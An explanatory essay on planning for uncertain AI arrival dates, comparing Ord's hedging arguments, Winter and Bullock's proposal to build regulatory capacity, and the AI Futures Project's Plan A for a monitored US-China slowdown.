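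For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on arrival in 2045. Their work matters only if AI does not take over, and Forethought thinks a later arrival makes a takeover less likely. Some activities also need the extra time, since students have to finish their training and a candidate for a state legislature may need a decade to reach national office.

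Delay also gives resources time to grow. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would have two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other funders would probably be spending more by then, which would make each addition to the community's resources less valuable.

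The number of people who can help prepare for the 2027 case also shrinks as time passes. By October 2026, its deadline was about 15 months away. A graduate who still needed two years of training could not help in time, however likely the 2027 case was, and would do better to prepare for a later date.

### Hedging on early arrival or betting on it

In *Broad Timelines*, from Forethought, Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it, which means planning as though early arrival will happen. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly, and he worries that some of them have begun to bet. He is unsure of this because nobody can see how all the effort is divided.

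Even a complete list of projects might not be enough to decide how to divide effort between early and late arrival. Suppose there is a 25% chance of early arrival and a 75% chance of late arrival, and returns diminish as in Cotton-Barratt's models. If today's planners have 100 units of work to divide, the best split depends on how much work other people will add before a late arrival.

| Work others add to the late case | Today's work for early arrival | Today's work for late arrival |
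|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 25 | 75 |
| 100 units | 50 | 50 |
| 200 units | 75 | 25 |
| 300 units | 100 | 0 |

In each row, the late case eventually gets three times as much work as the early case, which matches their probabilities. So a community that devotes three quarters of its effort to early arrival may be hedging sensibly, even if it thinks early arrival has only a 25% chance. This would be a mistake if the later help failed to come, perhaps because nobody had trained people to provide it.

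Even Kokotajlo's forecast, which has a median of 2030, gives reason to prepare for a late arrival. Ord divides the forecast's probability among American presidential terms as follows.

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later, if ever | 24% |

The next term is the most likely time of arrival, but a planner who prepared only for that would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord argues that describing Kokotajlo's median as "4 years" away would mislead almost everyone, because they would take it to mean three to five years, a far narrower range than Kokotajlo's.

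Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He gives about a one in five chance that AI will transform the world within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, although he had thought there was no longer time to write another. A project that takes five years therefore has to be 1.25 times as valuable as one that has its effect at once.

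On Kokotajlo's forecast, the book has about a one-half chance of coming too late, so it would have to be about twice as valuable to make up for that. The comparison is rough because the two men are forecasting different things. But Ord points out that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a good five-year project could be worth starting on either forecast. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

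The calculation probably overstates the value of long projects a little. It leaves out the chance that AI arrives in year 6, when the book has only begun to have an effect. It also leaves out the extra value of working on AI safety while few others do, which Ord says can matter more than the risk of being late.

Anyone preparing for a late arrival should also expect the world to have changed. Ord notes that nine years before he wrote, nobody had built a large language model. By 2035 different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and the public may have stopped listening to people who warned that AI was close. He therefore recommends that plans for late arrival depend less on the people now in charge of companies and governments, and that people avoid claims that would discredit them if AI takes longer to arrive. Avoiding such claims also protects efforts to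 prepare for early arrival, which will need public support until AI arrives.

### Building the ability to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, suggest that governments hedge by avoiding strict rules on AI for now while quickly building the ability to write and enforce good ones. They see a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Finding experts, setting up secure testing and writing the legal powers take years, so a government that waited for clear evidence would probably be too late.

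Their measures include requiring companies to report on their most advanced models, protecting employees who warn of dangers, testing models, and helping companies protect their models from theft. Governments would also hire more technical experts than they need now. According to Winter and Bullock, an American reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

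They prefer this to detailed early rules because lawmakers are bad at guessing what a technology will look like. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature.

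Winter and Bullock accept that most of these measures would be redundant if AI progress stalls. The loss would be mainly public money, and they think governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount of it. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted could still justify its cost a thousand times over. That implies a benefit of 20,000 times the cost if the measure works, which they assert but do not derive. A benefit that large would justify almost any programme, including bad ones, as in Pascal's mugging.

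The case for the proposal also holds with smaller numbers. Ord's one in five chance over five years equals a hazard rate of about 4.4% a year. By the hazard-rate rule, an agency that costs $100 million a year is then worth having if it would reduce the harm from AI's arrival by more than about $2.3 billion, a small amount for a technology that could change the world economy.

A stronger objection is that officials with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that legislatures can supervise the agencies, and they deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, which a government could turn against its opponents. But they also observe that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist. For the same reason, an agency built for AI that never arrives might be hard to close.

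### A slowdown with its own lead time

*AI 2040*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, makes a much more ambitious proposal called Plan A. The United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Many readers had taken *AI 2027* for a forecast, and the group labelled Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the changes should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

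Under Plan A, the two governments would locate nearly all the world's AI chips and monitor the data centres that hold them. Companies would publish their research, and several of them, in several countries, would be allowed to stay at a similar level. If the agreement failed, each government could destroy the data centres that the other had built since it was made. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, and without this option a new race could begin with ten or a hundred times as much as before.

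Monitoring equipment must be built before it can support an agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, gives a lead time of one to two years. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that a crash programme would take 6 to 18 months. He expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion and monitoring to add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

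Governments could start without the equipment by sending inspectors to confirm that the chips were switched off, but then customers couldn't use the chips either. Paying for the equipment early would let governments slow AI research without shutting down AI services. The low end of the group's estimate of the chance that something like Plan A happens is 5%. Suppose that is also the chance that anyone uses the equipment, and that it costs $5 billion. It would be worth building if using it would prevent more than $100 billion of harm.

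The agreement may come too late. In the scenario it begins in 2029, but Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which implies at least an even chance that the dangerous period starts before the agreement does. He told 80,000 Hours that he now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first, partly because a breakthrough could happen while the two governments were still negotiating.

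An agreement can also come too early. Astral Codex Ten points out that arms control treaties often collapse, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Under Plan A, about 1.5% of existing chips might remain hidden, and the group calculates that a country could use them to build a dangerous AI after a little over a decade. Better chips and methods would meanwhile make secret projects easier. If governments began a ten-year slowdown 20 years before they needed it, the slowdown might end before it did any good. This is a more serious drawback of preparing early than wasted salaries, and a reason to build the equipment now but wait for stronger evidence before imposing the full slowdown.

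Politics may prevent the plan. A reader commenting on the group's announcement doubted that American leaders would accept its view of superintelligence by 2028. The reader thought that leaders who did accept it would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them private and make a deal with China. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

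The proposals compare as follows.

| Measure | Lead time | Cost if AI arrives late | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to regulate, from Winter and Bullock | Several years | Public money and a small burden on companies | Governments can end it, though agencies tend to last |
| Monitoring equipment for Plan A | 6 months to 2 years | Under $10 billion at first, then up to 1% of the cost of new data centres | Easy before any agreement depends on it |
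| The slowdown in Plan A | Unknown, because rival governments have to agree | Delayed benefits, and an agreement that may fail before it is needed | Possible by design, but only by destroying data centres |

Winter and Bullock think that an international treaty prohibiting frontier AI development would be bad policy, so they would probably dislike much of Plan A. But they also support some of the steps Kokotajlo wants the American government to take now, such as hiring AI experts, testing models, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to disclose more. People who disagree about whether to slow AI down can therefore agree on much of the early preparation. Someone who expects AI to arrive late can support it too, since most of it would still be useful in 2040.

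### What governments and companies had done

Governments had taken some of these steps by 2026. Winter and Bullock report that California and New York had passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety policies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more detailed reports, some of which go to a regulator. These measures fit a strategy of preparing for early arrival, but they also help supervise existing models, so they do not show that the governments had chosen an early planning date.

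The American federal government had done less. It abandoned the Biden-era reporting rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, but his administration's AI Action Plan called for more testing of models and more technical staff. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for several years. The proposal would have made it harder to respond to an early arrival, because Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state ones.

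Britain's AI Security Institute had roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart and aimed to recruit researchers from leading AI companies. Winter and Bullock still think Britain spends far less than it should if it accepts that transformative AI could arrive within a decade.

Britain's Government Office for Science has also published official scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), to help policymakers plan for AI's uncertain future. The report states that it is not government policy. In 2023 the office developed an earlier set of scenarios for 2030, but it did not publish them until April 2025, less than six years before the end of 2030. Officials who want to prepare for transformative AI to arrive within a few years will need to work faster.

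AI companies have taken part in similar exercises. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop in Washington in July 2026 with 46 people from leading AI laboratories, trade unions, civil society and international organisations. They worked through two very different scenarios for AI and the economy, and looked for actions worth taking in 2026 whichever scenario proved more accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic have also proposed a larger role for the American government's testing centre. Neither the workshop nor the proposals bound any company to prepare by a particular date.
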